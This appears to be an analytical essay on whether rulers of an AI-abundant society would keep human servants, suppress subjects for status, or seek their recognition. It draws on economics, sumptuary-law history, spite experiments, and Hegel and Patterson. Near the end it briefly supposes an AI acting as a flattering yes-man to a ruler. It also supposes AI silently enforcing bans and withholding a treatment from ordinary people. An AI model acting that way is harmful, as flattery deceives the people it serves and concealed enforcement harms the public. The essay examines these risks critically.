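Many middle-class households in Britain and America once had a live-in servant. A few generations later hardly any did, though they were much richer. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners did some of the work, but servants had also become expensive. Women who would once have gone into service could earn more in shops, factories and offices, and have their evenings to themselves. Employers' incomes had risen, but so had the wages they had to match. Live-in servants are still common in places where well-off families live alongside very poor ones.

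This history is evidence against the idea that people automatically buy more service as their society gets richer. It doesn't show that people stopped wanting servants, since many families who gave up their maid might have kept her at the old price.

### Paying for the human touch

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas argues that demand for human work will survive automation. He expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that are worth more because a human provided them, such as the work of nurses, teachers, therapists and tailors. When machines made food cheap, people spent more on other things, and workers followed. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors and changing prices for about a quarter.

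Imas thinks part of the demand for human work will come from a wish to have what others can't. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay about twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off. In a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but that of an AI-made print by only 21%, apparently because buyers felt that a machine could always make another. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas went further and said that the number of copies made no difference to the AI print's value.

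These results suggest that human work can supply exclusivity that machines can't easily match. But someone who buys a print doesn't command the artist, and most of the relational sector consists of care and company. A patient who asks for a human nurse probably wants kindness or good judgment, and would be no happier if the nurse ranked below him. So demand for human work could grow enormously even if nobody wanted it for display.

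Imas doesn't claim that human work will dominate the economy, and he accepts that its share of total income may shrink. He also told Patel that his argument works only if humans are not like horses. Travellers wanted to reach their destination, and did not much mind when engines replaced horses. If patients would mind as little when machines replaced nurses, the argument fails. Imas says economists lack the data to tell how many jobs are like that.

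### What would a servant cost?

Suppose the ruling group gives everyone a guaranteed yearly stipend of s. A woman's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of what she has to spend, and serving in a ruler's household costs her d units of satisfaction. She will serve for a wage w if

ln(s + w) − d ≥ ln(s)

Adding d to both sides and taking exponentials gives s + w ≥ s e^d, so the lowest wage she will accept is

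w = s(e^d − 1)

If d is 0.1, serving is as unpleasant to her as losing about 9.5% of her stipend, and she needs a wage of about 10.5% of the stipend to do it. On a stipend of $1 million, that is about $105,000.

A ruler with $1 trillion a year could afford about 9.5 million such servants. If everyone, including him, became ten times richer, he could still afford only 9.5 million, because each would cost ten times as much. The number he can afford depends on the ratio of his fortune to other people's stipends, so getting richer gets him more servants only if his fortune grows faster than their stipends. If the stipends rose tenfold, to $10 million, and his fortune stayed the same, he could afford 950,000.

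A ruler who wanted the largest possible household, and not just a well-staffed palace, would therefore have a motive to keep other people's stipends low, since 950,000 servants should already be enough to staff a palace.

Unpleasant service costs far more. The table keeps the stipend at $1 million and the ruler's income at $1 trillion.

| Cost of serving (d) | As bad as losing this share of the stipend | Lowest wage | Servants he can afford |
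|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | $105,000 | 9.5 million |
| 1 | 63% | $1.7 million | 582,000 |
| 3 | 95% | $19 million | 52,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | $22 billion | 45 |

A very rich man can thus hire enough footmen to fill a small city, but hardly anyone who would hate the job. Some people might even like it. If d were −0.1, the woman would give up as much as 9.5% of her stipend for the job. Veblen noticed that servants who helped with a lord's own pursuits, such as hunting and fighting, could share in the honour.

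The formula treats every doubling of income as equally valuable, which means that everybody has a price. That may be wrong for people who are already rich. Suppose her satisfaction is instead

1 − e^(−c)

where c is her spending in millions of dollars. However much she spends, it can't exceed 1. If serving costs her 0.1, she will do it for $317,000 on a stipend of $1 million and for $1.34 million on a stipend of $2 million. Above about $2.3 million she will refuse any wage, because she is already within 0.1 of the most that money can do for her.

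Complete abundance causes a similar difficulty. If every household had a machine that made any product for free, a ruler might have to pay his butler with something it couldn't make, such as coastal land or an hour of the ruler's company. Hiring people may therefore become harder as a society approaches complete abundance.

### A stipend that the ruler can stop

So far the stipend has been the woman's to keep whether or not she serves. If the ruler can stop it, her position is like that of Smith's tenants at will. Suppose refusing would leave her with $10,000 a year instead of $1 million. She will then serve for no wage at all as long as

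d < ln(1,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 4.6

In the table's terms, she would accept considerably worse work than the kind that costs $19 million a year to hire for. If the ruler raised her stipend to $10 million and the alternative stayed at $10,000, the limit would rise to 6.9. A larger stipend reduces what he can get her to do if it is guaranteed but increases it if he can take it away, so her independence may depend more on who can cut off her income than on how large it is.

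If there were several rulers, they might compete for vassals by offering people incomes in return for fealty. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, each with a guaranteed stipend of $1 million, and serving lowers a person's utility by 0.1. One lord with $100 million could hire about 950 of them at the lowest wage they would accept. If two such lords each spent everything trying to have the larger household, they would bid wages up to $200,000, nearly double the minimum, and end up with 500 servants each.

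This competition would benefit the townspeople only if they were free to leave one lord for the other. The lords could save money by agreeing not to hire each other's servants, or by taking servants by force. Medieval lords had a reason to treat their followers well because they might need them in a fight, but rulers with machine armies would not have that reason.

### Machine servants and rival fortunes

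The economist Philip Trammell doubts that human work will keep its value. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reasons that people will eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want and will spend the rest of their money on singers. People did become much richer, but they also invented cars and smartphones, and the share of spending on singers is still close to zero. Intelligent machines could keep inventing things that rich people would rather have than another servant. Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, because medicine and teaching have a human element too. But the comparison seems fair for a lord choosing between musicians in his hall and a better carriage.

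Trammell also points out that human service can take up its buyer's time. Someone who prefers driverless taxis won't take one with a driver even if it is free. Human waiters and tour guides may well lose customers for this reason. Veblen's footmen would be less likely to lose their jobs, since they can impress visitors without taking up their employer's time.

Rulers might also prefer to compete over wealth itself. Suppose two of them have equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half his return on his household, so his fortune grows by 5% a year. After fifty years the first is about ten times richer. Trammell expects wealth to concentrate among people who compete by investing, whether through prestigious companies or through their place on the list of the richest. He notes that some people already give up part of their return to own sports teams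 and racehorses.

If the chief status good is the one on which rulers spend most, this is a good reason to doubt that it would be service. But rulers could keep very large households for a small share of their income. A ruler with an income of $1 trillion a year could employ 10,000 servants at $105,000 each for about 0.1% of it. Even a ruler who cared mainly about his place on the rich list could afford that.

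Whether he would choose people over machines depends on what he wanted them for. Machines should make better butlers, since they don't get tired or gossip, so he would choose them if he wanted good service. But they would be useless for display if everyone had them. If machines looked exactly like people, human servants might also lose some of their display value, because visitors couldn't tell the two apart. Employers would then need some proof that their staff were human, and Imas lists certifying where things come from among the jobs of the future.

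A ruler might find machines disappointing if he wanted power over a person, as Pikulina and Tergiman's students did. A machine that convincingly imitated begging and sulking might still satisfy some people.

### Is a paid servant subordinate?

If a woman with a guaranteed million dollars a year accepts another $150,000 to carry trays for a ruler, she considers herself better off, and she can quit at any time. The ruler decides what she does during working hours, but only because she agreed to it. She has given up no more independence than an actor who plays a maid. If rulers wanted servants only for show, they could have thousands on these terms without anyone having to be poor or afraid.

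These terms would not suit a ruler who hated having to persuade people. He would have to offer the woman a wage, keep her reasonably content and accept that she might resign. To avoid this, he would have to take away her stipend or forbid her to leave, even though he could easily afford to pay her.

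## Would people at the top hold others down to stay ahead?

A person can stay ahead of others by rising or by pushing them down. Suppose a duke owns ten silk gowns and a merchant owns four. If the merchant buys three more, the duke can restore his lead by buying three himself or by having the merchant's new ones confiscated. Either way the gap returns to six gowns, but the merchant loses his three new gowns if they are confiscated.

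A ruler's motive for holding people down depends on how he measures his lead. If he only wants to be first, he has no reason to hold back people who can't overtake him. If he cares how far ahead he is, other people's gains reduce his lead even when no one can overtake him. A ruler with $1 trillion whose subjects have $1 million each is a million times richer than each of them. To become two million times richer, he must either gain another trillion dollars or halve their wealth. If he already owned everything else within reach, only the second would be possible.

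### Who could wear purple

Sumptuary laws limit what people of a given rank may wear, eat, own or display. England's laws of 1483 allowed only the king, the queen and the king's mother, children, brothers and sisters to wear cloth of gold or purple silk. *The Political Economy of Status Competition* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) collects this and many other cases from the work of historians.

Enforcing such rules took many people. Elizabethan London appointed men of substance in every ward to look for offenders, and soon needed more of them. A lawyer lost his office after he came before the Privy Council in 1591 or 1592 wearing great ruffs and other clothes reserved for nobles. England repealed its sumptuary laws in 1603, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sumptuary Laws*.

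Italian cities punished the people who made forbidden clothes as well as the people who wore them. Florence fined the tailor of a garment more than its owner, and could take a woman's fine out of her dowry. Venice fined and imprisoned shoemakers whose platform shoes were too high. Some Venetian fines came to 25 ducats, eight times the monthly fee of the notary who handled the cases. But in 1427 Florence could not find citizens willing to sit on its enforcement board and had to reassign other officials.

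The best record of enforcement comes from Wildberg, a small community in Württemberg. A surviving booklet lists the clothing fines for the twelve months from February 1713. The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie counted 110 people in it, or about one in twelve of the roughly 1,300 inhabitants. Most had worn small forbidden items or calico. The government was clearly trying to enforce the rules, but many people were still willing to risk a fine.

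Between 182 BC and 18 BC, Roman lawmakers repeatedly passed sumptuary laws limiting how many guests a host could invite to a banquet and which foods he could serve, but they rarely enforced them. Because the laws mainly affected people rich enough to give banquets, they look more like an agreement among rivals to stop outspending one another than an elite's attempt to hold down the poor. A similar agreement might suit Bostrom's yacht owners.

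### Why the laws came and went

Desierto and Koyama try to explain why European sumptuary laws multiplied as commoners grew richer and then disappeared as they grew richer still. In their model, an elite takes a share of the country's income and everyone else keeps the rest. Both groups buy ordinary goods, x, and fine clothing, l. Once a society is rich enough for fine clothing to matter, the elite's satisfaction is

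u(x_E, l_E − l_B)

where E stands for the elite and B for everyone else. The second term is the distance between the two groups' clothing, so the elite loses whenever commoners dress better. It can widen the distance by buying more clothes or by passing a law, but a law costs money to enforce, and commoners can break it if they are willing to risk a fine.

In an invented example, a law costs a noble 20 florins a year to run, and a merchant who breaks it can expect to pay 60 florins in fines.

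- When the merchant can spend only 5 florins on silk, the noble can restore the gap by spending 5 more himself, so the law isn't worth passing.
- When the merchant can spend 50, the fine deters him, and the law saves the noble 30 florins.
- When the merchant can spend 300, he may well wear the silk and pay the fine. The noble is then paying for a law that no longer protects his lead, and he does better to drop it and buy more silk.

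The model therefore predicts few laws in poor societies, many in moderately prosperous ones and few again in rich ones. Desierto and Koyama find roughly this pattern in a collection of 1,181 laws from across Europe between 1100 and 1850. However, estimates of medieval incomes are imprecise, and the pattern is less certain when they compare each country only with itself over time. For most laws, the collection also records only that a government passed them, not what they contained. A large number of laws doesn't necessarily mean strict control either, because a city may have kept renewing a ban that people ignored.

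For a better test of the rise, they use outbreaks of plague in Italian cities. Plague killed workers, which raised the survivors' wages, and the timing of local outbreaks after the Black Death was largely a matter of chance. Each outbreak in the previous two decades was associated with about a fifth more sumptuary laws. The result held when they left out the Black Death and the half-century after it, so it is less likely that the shock of that first epidemic explains the whole result. Plague might still have led to more laws partly by changing people's attitudes to luxury or to God.

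There is less evidence on the laws' decline, because the Italian data stop at 1500. In France, where there are income estimates for five centuries, the number of laws rises and then falls as income grows. French critics in the eighteenth century complained that people got round each ban by switching to another luxury. Merchants in Tokugawa Japan similarly wore plain robes with expensive silk linings. Ready-made clothes became so cheap that an English servant could buy a gown for about a week's wages, and the guilds that had helped to police tailors were losing their power. These changes made enforcement harder, as the model requires, but cheap finery may also have made clothes a less reliable sign of rank and so less worth fighting over.

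The link between plague and sumptuary laws was strong in republics and in cities with a history of self-government, but weak or absent in cities under a single ruler. Desierto and Koyama think this is because an elite that takes most of the income is too far ahead to be threatened by a merchant wearing silk. They argue that the Medici, too, were so rich that they had less need of such laws. This is encouraging for anyone who fears a ruling group, because one millions of times richer than everyone else might care even less what its subjects wore.

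But a despot who takes most of his subjects' income has already held them down, and he doesn't need to forbid silk to people who can't afford it. The finding suggests that an enormous lead makes petty restrictions unnecessary. It doesn't show what a ruler would do if abundance let his subjects start to close the gap.

### Rank, thrift or trade?

Governments rarely said they passed these laws to protect the elite's lead. A 1420 ordinance in Palermo appealed to scripture. The English law of 1563 linked luxury with crime, and French laws of the early seventeenth century were meant to stop money flowing to Italian silk makers. Other rulers worried that subjects who spent everything on clothes would have nothing left for taxes. Guilds had an interest in keeping out foreign luxuries. London's Merchant Taylors also jailed members for dressing too richly.

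Some of these reasons were probably sincere. *Why Study Sumptuary Law?* (Hunt, 1996) begins with an English statute of 1336 that limited the number of courses at meals for everyone, whatever their rank. Nobles had to obey some of the French edicts too. *The Fabric of Everyday Life* (Gillain) shows a seventeenth-century engraving of a courtier who has swapped his finery for plainer clothes to comply with the latest edict and claims, not very convincingly, to be glad.

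The exemptions in these laws help us tell the motives apart. A government that wanted to save its people money or protect local weavers should have restricted nobles too, since they spent the most on foreign silk. Only a concern with rank easily explains why a law would forbid purple to an earl but allow it to the king's sister. Authorities sometimes admitted this concern, as when authorities in Nuremberg complained in 1657 that extravagant dress had left the classes "barely to be known apart".

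This test works less well for the laws as a whole. Desierto and Koyama define sumptuary laws as ones that favour one class over another, so the status motive is partly built into the definition. The exemptions could also serve a practical purpose, since officials had to recognise a lord to obey him. The status motive still seems the best explanation for the rules that discriminated by class, but those rules often passed because people with other motives supported them.

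Sumptuary laws may also have defeated their own purpose. Hunt's *The Fundamental Contradiction of Sumptuary Regulation* cites Montaigne, who thought that letting only princes eat turbot or wear velvet and gold lace would make everybody else want them more. If he was right, an elite that wants people to stop competing would do better to make luxuries look ridiculous than to ban them.

### Rulers who fear growth

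Elites have done far worse than ban certain clothes. After the Black Death, they also passed laws to hold down workers' wages, which saved employers money. Material abundance would remove that motive, but a ruler might still fear that people who had grown rich could overthrow him.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that fear of losing power can lead rulers to block new technology even when it would make them richer. Growth often weakens what keeps a ruler in power, making the ruler easier to replace. The Austrian emperor Francis I reportedly refused to support a railway because it might bring revolution.

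Their model predicts that a very secure ruler will not bother to block growth, and that a ruler with strong competitors won't dare to. The danger is a ruler who faces little competition but could still lose power. Suppose, for example, that ruling brings in $100 million and a new technology would raise that to $150 million. The ruler compares the income he can expect if he blocks the technology with what he can expect if he allows it.

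| Ruler | Chance of keeping power if he blocks | If he allows | Expected income if he blocks | If he allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 100% | 98% | $100 million | $147 million |
| Threatened | 90% | 50% | $90 million | $75 million |
| Facing strong competitors | 30% | 50% | $30 million | $75 million |

Only the threatened ruler blocks it. The third ruler allows the technology because his competitors would use its absence against him.

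Fear and the desire for status can therefore lead to the same policy for a while, but security removes only the fear. The secure ruler in the table has no reason to keep people poor if fear is his only motive. If he also hates to see them catch up, he might still block the technology. He would probably object most to growth that favours the people below him, as the rise in wages after the plague did.

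Few historical cases cleanly test whether people at the top would hold others down just to stay ahead, because hardly any rulers have been completely secure. A king who forbade merchants to dress like lords may have disliked seeing them do so, or he may have suspected that they would soon expect to share his power. Experiments can at least remove the threat to power.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

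In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Zizzo and Oswald put people in groups of four and let them win money by betting. A computer also gave extra money to the two players in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then pay to destroy the others' winnings, though they could not make any money by doing so. The price varied between sessions from 2p to 25p for each pound destroyed.

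In the experiment, 62.5% of participants paid to destroy other players' money, and the average player lost almost half of what she had. Most of this destruction came from players with less money, out of envy or resentment of unfairness. Players who had missed out on the extra money targeted those who had received it, and they destroyed undeserved gifts more readily than winnings from bets.

The favoured players also destroyed money, but less predictably. About 15% of those who destroyed money took at least as much away from the poorer players as from the other favoured player. None of the disadvantaged players who destroyed money did this. One favoured participant, who had also won the most, said he expected the others to attack him, "So I fried them first". *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2016) reports later experiments in which favoured players became more aggressive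 when they could steal money as well as destroy it. People at the top may therefore hold others down because they expect to be envied, whether or not they enjoy being ahead.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The pleasure of being nasty*, tried to rule out resentment by giving both players in a pair the same expected amount. Either player could destroy the other's money at no cost. When the victim would know who had done it, people destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. The rate rose to almost 40% when chance might also destroy some, so that the victim could not be sure the other player was to blame.

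In their review of such experiments, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, Jeon and Mago (2026) regard this as evidence that some people enjoy doing harm, and say that anonymity rules out status-seeking. The claim about anonymity seems too strong. Anonymity stops a player from impressing anyone, but when two players start out equal, one who destroys the other's money still knows she has ended up ahead.

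Fear accounts for much of the destruction. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. Someone used this power 77.8% of the time when both players had it, and never when only one did. In a similar study, about half of the participants attacked a partner who could attack them, but only 4% attacked a partner who couldn't. Most of those who had attacked chose to defend themselves instead when given that option.

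But some people destroy others' money even when their own is safe. In two other studies, only one player could destroy money, and 11% of people did so in one study and 15.5% in the other. We might worry about a similar share of a ruling group that had nothing to fear, although destroying a stranger's few pounds in a laboratory is very different from keeping a population poor.

### Do people destroy more when they are ahead?

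Experiments on people who are already ahead are the most relevant to rulers, and their results conflict. In *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences* (Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen, 2011), French students could pay 10 points to cut a partner's payoff by 50. The partner was sometimes richer and sometimes poorer than the student, and could not retaliate. Among 57 students who faced both situations, 26 destroyed points more often when they were ahead, and 12 did so more often when they were behind. When students had far more than their partners, the destruction rate was about a third or higher. Both the researchers and the students in the role of victim had expected envy to be the main motive.

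The pattern reversed when the experimenters described the same choice as creating income. A student could now gain 10 points for herself and 50 for her partner, or leave things as they were. The possible final payoffs were the same as before, but students who were ahead were less spiteful than students who were behind. Overall, students chose the harmful option about a quarter of the time under both descriptions. If the same holds for rulers, it matters whether they see abundance as something they could create for their subjects or as something their subjects already have and could lose.

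Other work suggests that being ahead makes people less destructive, though this result doesn't hold in every analysis. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants, who took about 30% of their opportunities to destroy money. People put ahead by luck or by the experimenter destroyed money less often than people in equal pairs. But the difference disappeared when the researchers included only games like those of Zizzo and Oswald and of Abbink and Sadrieh, and controlled for other features of the experiments.

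Players who won their lead may also behave differently from players who were given it. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago review, people first competed and then could destroy one another's money. Winners destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did. This suggests that members of a ruling group who had to beat many rivals to gain power may be more willing to hold others down.

In a study in Namibia, 40% of herders from areas with poor grazing paid to destroy another person's money, compared with 23.3% of herders from better areas. This gives some reason for hope, because if scarcity makes people nastier, abundance might make them kinder. But even in the better areas, almost a quarter of herders chose to do harm.

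### Someone to look down on

People near the bottom can also want to hold others down. In *Last-Place Aversion*, Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2014) gave participants random amounts of money and ranked them by how much they had. Those in last place took gambles that might move them up, while those ranked higher turned the same gambles down.

In another of their games, participants chose whether to give money to the person one place above them or one place below. Those second from last were the most likely to give it to the richer person. A gift to the person below could have left the giver in last place. Kuziemko and colleagues similarly found in American survey data that people earning just above the minimum wage were the most likely to oppose raising it. These workers might also have feared for their jobs or expected prices to rise, so the survey is weaker evidence than the game.

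Rulers are in no danger of coming last, so an aversion to last place gives them no motive to hold others down. But it could give them allies. If rulers gave one part of the population slightly more than another, the better-off part might defend the arrangement even though the rulers kept nearly all the wealth. England's sumptuary laws had this kind of support from people below the king. In the late fourteenth century, members of Parliament lobbied for the laws to be brought back and strictly enforced.

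However, Dawes, Fowler and colleagues found in *Egalitarian motives in humans* that people pay to raise others' incomes as well as to reduce them, even when they have no cooperation to reward or enforce. It is hard to predict from games played for small sums whether second-from-last people in a very rich society would side with the rulers or with the people below them.

### If enforcement cost nothing

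Obedient AI would change elites' incentives in Desierto and Koyama's model. Sumptuary laws stopped being worthwhile for elites because inspectors were expensive and rich commoners could afford to break the rules. If the noble in the earlier example could enforce his law for free and catch every offender, he would gain from banning the merchant's silk whether the merchant could spend 5 florins on it or 300. The disappearance of sumptuary laws from rich countries is therefore weak evidence that a ruling group with such AI would not revive them.

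Florence and Venice punished tailors and shoemakers under their sumptuary laws because a city had far fewer of them than of customers. If one group controlled the machines that made everything, it might not need to catch anyone, because it could set the machines to reject orders for purple silk. Nobody would need to search houses, and the group would not have Florence's trouble finding citizens to serve on an enforcement board.

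Rulers would also lose less production by holding people down than they did in the past. An elite that kept its merchants poor had less to tax, and a king who refused to allow a railway had a smaller economy to fund his army. A ruling group supplied by machines would not have these losses.

Making it easier to hold others down would not make rulers want to do so if they didn't already. In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, people were about as likely to destroy others' money when each pound destroyed cost them 25p as when it cost 2p, which suggests that price mostly affects how much harm willing people do. Across games of that type, however, Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed money less often when they had to pay to do it. A ruler's willingness to hold people down could also matter more than a student's, since a single order to the machines might affect everyone alive.

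In Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, people were over four times as likely to destroy someone's money when the victim might blame chance, which suggests that people at the top may be more willing to hold others down if they can hide it. Everyone in Wildberg knew that calico existed and who had forbidden it. But if a ruling group told its AI not to develop a treatment that would let ordinary people live as long as their rulers, those people might never learn that the treatment was possible.

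## Can a ruler win recognition from people he dominates?

A ruler who holds other people down can stay ahead of them, but he may also want them to think well of him, and he can't confiscate a good opinion as he can confiscate silk. According to an old argument, dominating people makes their good opinion worthless to the person who dominates them. If so, a ruling group would have a selfish reason to leave others free. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

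1. The ruler wants recognition.
2. Praise gives him recognition only if he respects the judgment of the person who offers it and that person was free to withhold it.
3. Subjugating people destroys his respect for their judgment or their freedom to withhold praise.
4. Therefore the people he subjugates can't give him the recognition he wants.

### A tyrant's complaint

In Xenophon's *Hiero*, an ancient Greek dialogue, the poet Simonides supposes that despots put up with toil and danger for honour, since everyone rises from their seats and makes way for them. The despot Hiero replies that people who stand up out of fear are not honouring anyone. They also give presents to a ruler they hate, he says, when they have most reason to fear him. In his view, real honour goes to a benefactor, for whom people make way out of love.

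Simonides asks why Hiero doesn't give up his power, then. Hiero says that no despot can, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed or serve all the prison terms he has imposed. A ruler whose machines would protect him in retirement might find it easier to step down.

Simonides also points out that a friendly word from a ruler pleases people more than the same word from an ordinary citizen. A ruler can therefore win more gratitude with less effort, and one who made everybody rich could presumably win a great deal. But if he could take the riches back, his subjects would have a reason to look grateful whether they were or not. To get honest thanks, he might have to give them incomes that he could not stop.

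### The lord and the bondsman

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave the argument its best-known form in a chapter of *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) on lordship and bondage. He starts from the claim that people are fully conscious of themselves only when somebody else acknowledges them. Two people meet, each sure of his own importance and each needing the other to confirm it. They fight, and each risks his life to show that he cares about more than staying alive. If one kills the other, the winner has nobody left to acknowledge him. But if one gives in out of fear, he becomes a bondsman and the other his lord.

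The lord wanted an independent person to confirm his worth, but by winning the fight he has made that person dependent. The bondsman obeys him and does all the work, so the lord can enjoy the results. Hegel calls the recognition the lord gets "one-sided and unequal". The bondsman does better in the long run. Fear of death has loosened his attachment to everything he used to rely on, and by shaping things through his work, he discovers that he has a mind of his own.

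Alexandre Kojève, whose reading of Hegel became influential in France, put the desire for recognition at the centre of human life. In *An Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (1947), he describes it as wanting another person to accept my value as his own value. Kojève thought that the master risks his life for recognition but never gets it, because he treats the slave as a thing, and the regard of a thing is worth nothing to him (Riley, 1981, *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève*). He called mastery "an existential impasse". In his account, the slave finds a way out by working, which changes both the world and himself, and history ends in a state whose citizens are all free.

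If machines did all the work, subjects could not discover their independence through labour, as Hegel's bondsman does, and a ruler would not need them as the lord needs his bondsman. But the ruler would still struggle to win recognition. Praise from an obedient machine would mean even less than a bondsman's if the machine praised him only because he wanted it to.

Kojève seems too quick to assume that a master must despise his slaves' judgment. A Roman who owned a Greek tutor might think him the best judge of poetry in the city. But if the Roman read him some verses and the tutor called them excellent, the Roman couldn't rely on the praise, because the tutor could hardly have said anything else. So the argument can rest on the slave's lack of freedom alone.

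### Recognition as an equal or as a superior

Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished natural self-love, a concern for one's own safety and comfort, from *amour-propre*, a self-love that depends on how a person compares with others and what they think of him. In *Emile, or On Education* (1762), he calls even power servile when it relies on public opinion, because someone who leads people through their prejudices has to follow those prejudices. A ruler with machine police could ignore his subjects' opinions and keep his power, but if he suffered from *amour-propre*, his self-esteem would still depend on what they thought of him.

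In *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love*, the philosopher Frederick Neuhouser argues that *amour-propre*, the concern for one's standing among others, is not bad in itself, since a person can want equal standing. It causes the harm Rousseau complained of when it becomes inflamed, for example when people need to be above everyone else.

Francis Fukuyama, who took up Kojève's ideas in *The End of History and the Last Man*, calls the desire for recognition as an equal *isothymia* and the desire for recognition as a superior *megalothymia*. A ruler with the first desire can't satisfy it while he dominates people, because they would have to treat him as an equal when he plainly isn't one.

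People can freely acknowledge someone as their superior, so megalothymia, the desire to be recognized as superior, is not necessarily hopeless. A chess champion can win this recognition from the players she beats, and their praise means something because they could also say that she played badly. A ruler could win the same kind of praise for his poems or his chess, but it means less if he also decides what happens to people who don't admire him.

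### Masters who had an audience

The argument shows at most that a ruler can't get recognition from the people he subjugates, and he may be able to get it from others. The sociologist Orlando Patterson makes this objection in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), a comparison of slave societies from many periods. He completely rejects the idea of an impasse, because masters usually got the recognition they needed from other free people. In almost all large slaveholding societies, many free people owned no slaves, and even the poorest of them were proud not to be slaves. Through this pride, they endorsed a system of honour that put the masters at the top.

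The slaves' degradation added to this honour. In ancient Rome, a large retinue of slaves raised a man's reputation among his peers. In Kuwait, according to a British visitor whom Patterson quotes, a lord would avenge an injury to his slave more fiercely than an injury to his own son, because only the injury to the slave affected his honour. The Arab planters of Zanzibar prized *heshima*, or respect, which required a good family, aristocratic manners and a large retinue. Their slaves brought them prestige whether or not the clove trade was doing well.

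Patterson adds that most slaves in most precapitalist societies were not kept mainly for their labor, and that some may have cost their masters more than they produced. This weakens the hope that rulers would lose interest in subjugating people once machines did the work. A ruler who wanted his friends' recognition would have a reason to dominate others if his friends admired him for the number of people at his mercy, and a reason to stop if they thought it vulgar.

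Patterson found one important exception in the slave colonies of the Caribbean and in the Banda Islands under the Dutch, where nearly every free person was a master. Apart from one another, the masters had only their slaves to honour them, and Patterson sees in this something close to the crisis that Hegel described. The masters stopped trying to be honourable, built no great manors and indulged their appetites. Those who made a fortune often went home to live in Europe. Patterson thinks they did so largely because free people there could admire them for it, although fear of tropical disease must also have made them keen to leave.

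These masters had peers, but their peers' regard was apparently not enough. Perhaps each wanted the others to look up to him, and none would. Patterson concludes that a culture of honour based on slavery needs "a substantial free population". A ruling group of a dozen people above an unfree population would resemble Banda much more than Rome, and its members would have no outside society to return to, as Banda's masters had in Europe.

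Some philosophers would say that none of this counts against Hegel. Siep (2014), in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, notes that Marxists took the reversal of lord and bondsman to be a central message of the *Phenomenology of Spirit*, whereas some recent scholars deny that the chapter is about social practices or history at all. *How Would Hegel's Phenomenology of Spirit Be Relevant Today?* takes the second view and applies it to Patterson. On this reading, Hegel describes two forms of consciousness that don't yet have laws, customs or a community to draw on, so facts about free Romans who owned no slaves are irrelevant. This may well answer Patterson's objection to Hegel. But if the chapter isn't about real masters, we can't infer from it alone what a real ruler would do, and Patterson's evidence becomes the better guide.

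### Rulers who settle for fear

Many rulers seem content with deference they know is forced. The Roman historian Suetonius reports that the emperor Caligula liked to quote a line of verse to the effect that people could hate him as long as they feared him. A man who bows to avoid a beating proves that the ruler can make him bow, even if he doesn't admire the ruler. That is enough for a ruler who wants dominance but not recognition. Some people seem to want power even without an audience, as Gidseg's experiment suggested.

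According to Patterson, Roman masters demanded more than obedience from their slaves. The philosopher Seneca distinguished what a slave did because he had to from what he did "not by command but voluntarily", and masters valued the second kind of service. They evidently thought they sometimes got it, but they may have been mistaken, since a slave who seemed devoted could expect better treatment than one who merely did his job.

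We can't learn much about the desire for recognition from past rulers' efforts to be popular, because a king who staged parades and gave out bread may have wanted to win his people's love or to avoid a revolt.

### What frightened people say

Hiero's remark about presents points to a practical problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe, in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*, calls the "dictator's dilemma." The more people fear a dictator, the better they hide their dislike of him, and the less he knows about how much support he has. In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Timur Kuran calls this concealment "preference falsification." It misleads other subjects as well as the ruler, because each subject hears only what the others dare to say.

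Suppose a ruler has 200 subjects, of whom 60 really admire him. The table shows how their praise changes as he becomes more frightening.

| Subjects' situation | Admirers who praise him | Others who praise him | Chance that a person praising him means it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to criticise him | 54 of 60 | 14 of 140 | 79% |
| Risky to criticise him | 57 of 60 | 70 of 140 | 45% |
| Fatal to criticise him | 60 of 60 | 140 of 140 | 30% |

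As the number of people praising him rises from 68 to 200, their praise becomes less informative. In the last row he learns nothing from it, because 30% is also the share of all his subjects who admire him.

AI might solve this problem. If it read people's private messages and watched their faces, it could perhaps work out who meant what they said, though the ruler would still have to want to know. Seth Herd, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks a very capable AI would flatter its ruler only if he told it to, and that he would remember giving the order. Herd's opponent in a 2026 debate about rule by one or a few people, who writes as cousin_it, expects rulers to insist on a yes-man from the start, as they always have.

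A ruler who learned the truth would find that he had 60 sincere admirers, even where criticism was fatal. They could not safely have withheld their praise, but they did not give it out of fear. If the tutor truly loves his master's verses, it is not obvious why his opinion should count for less because he would have had to pretend to love them if he hadn't. The argument's requirement that admirers be free to withhold praise therefore looks too strict. It matters more that they admire him for reasons other than his power over them. But a ruler who controls what people can read, and whom they can compare him with, may have produced even their sincere opinions.

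### Admiration made to order

According to *Masters and Slaves* in First Things, Kojève saw political history as a long attempt by masters to dominate inwardly the people they had already beaten outwardly. Patterson finds no evidence that any group of slaves ever came to share their masters' low opinion of them. If he is right, slaveholders failed to dominate their slaves inwardly, though AI might allow a ruler to succeed.

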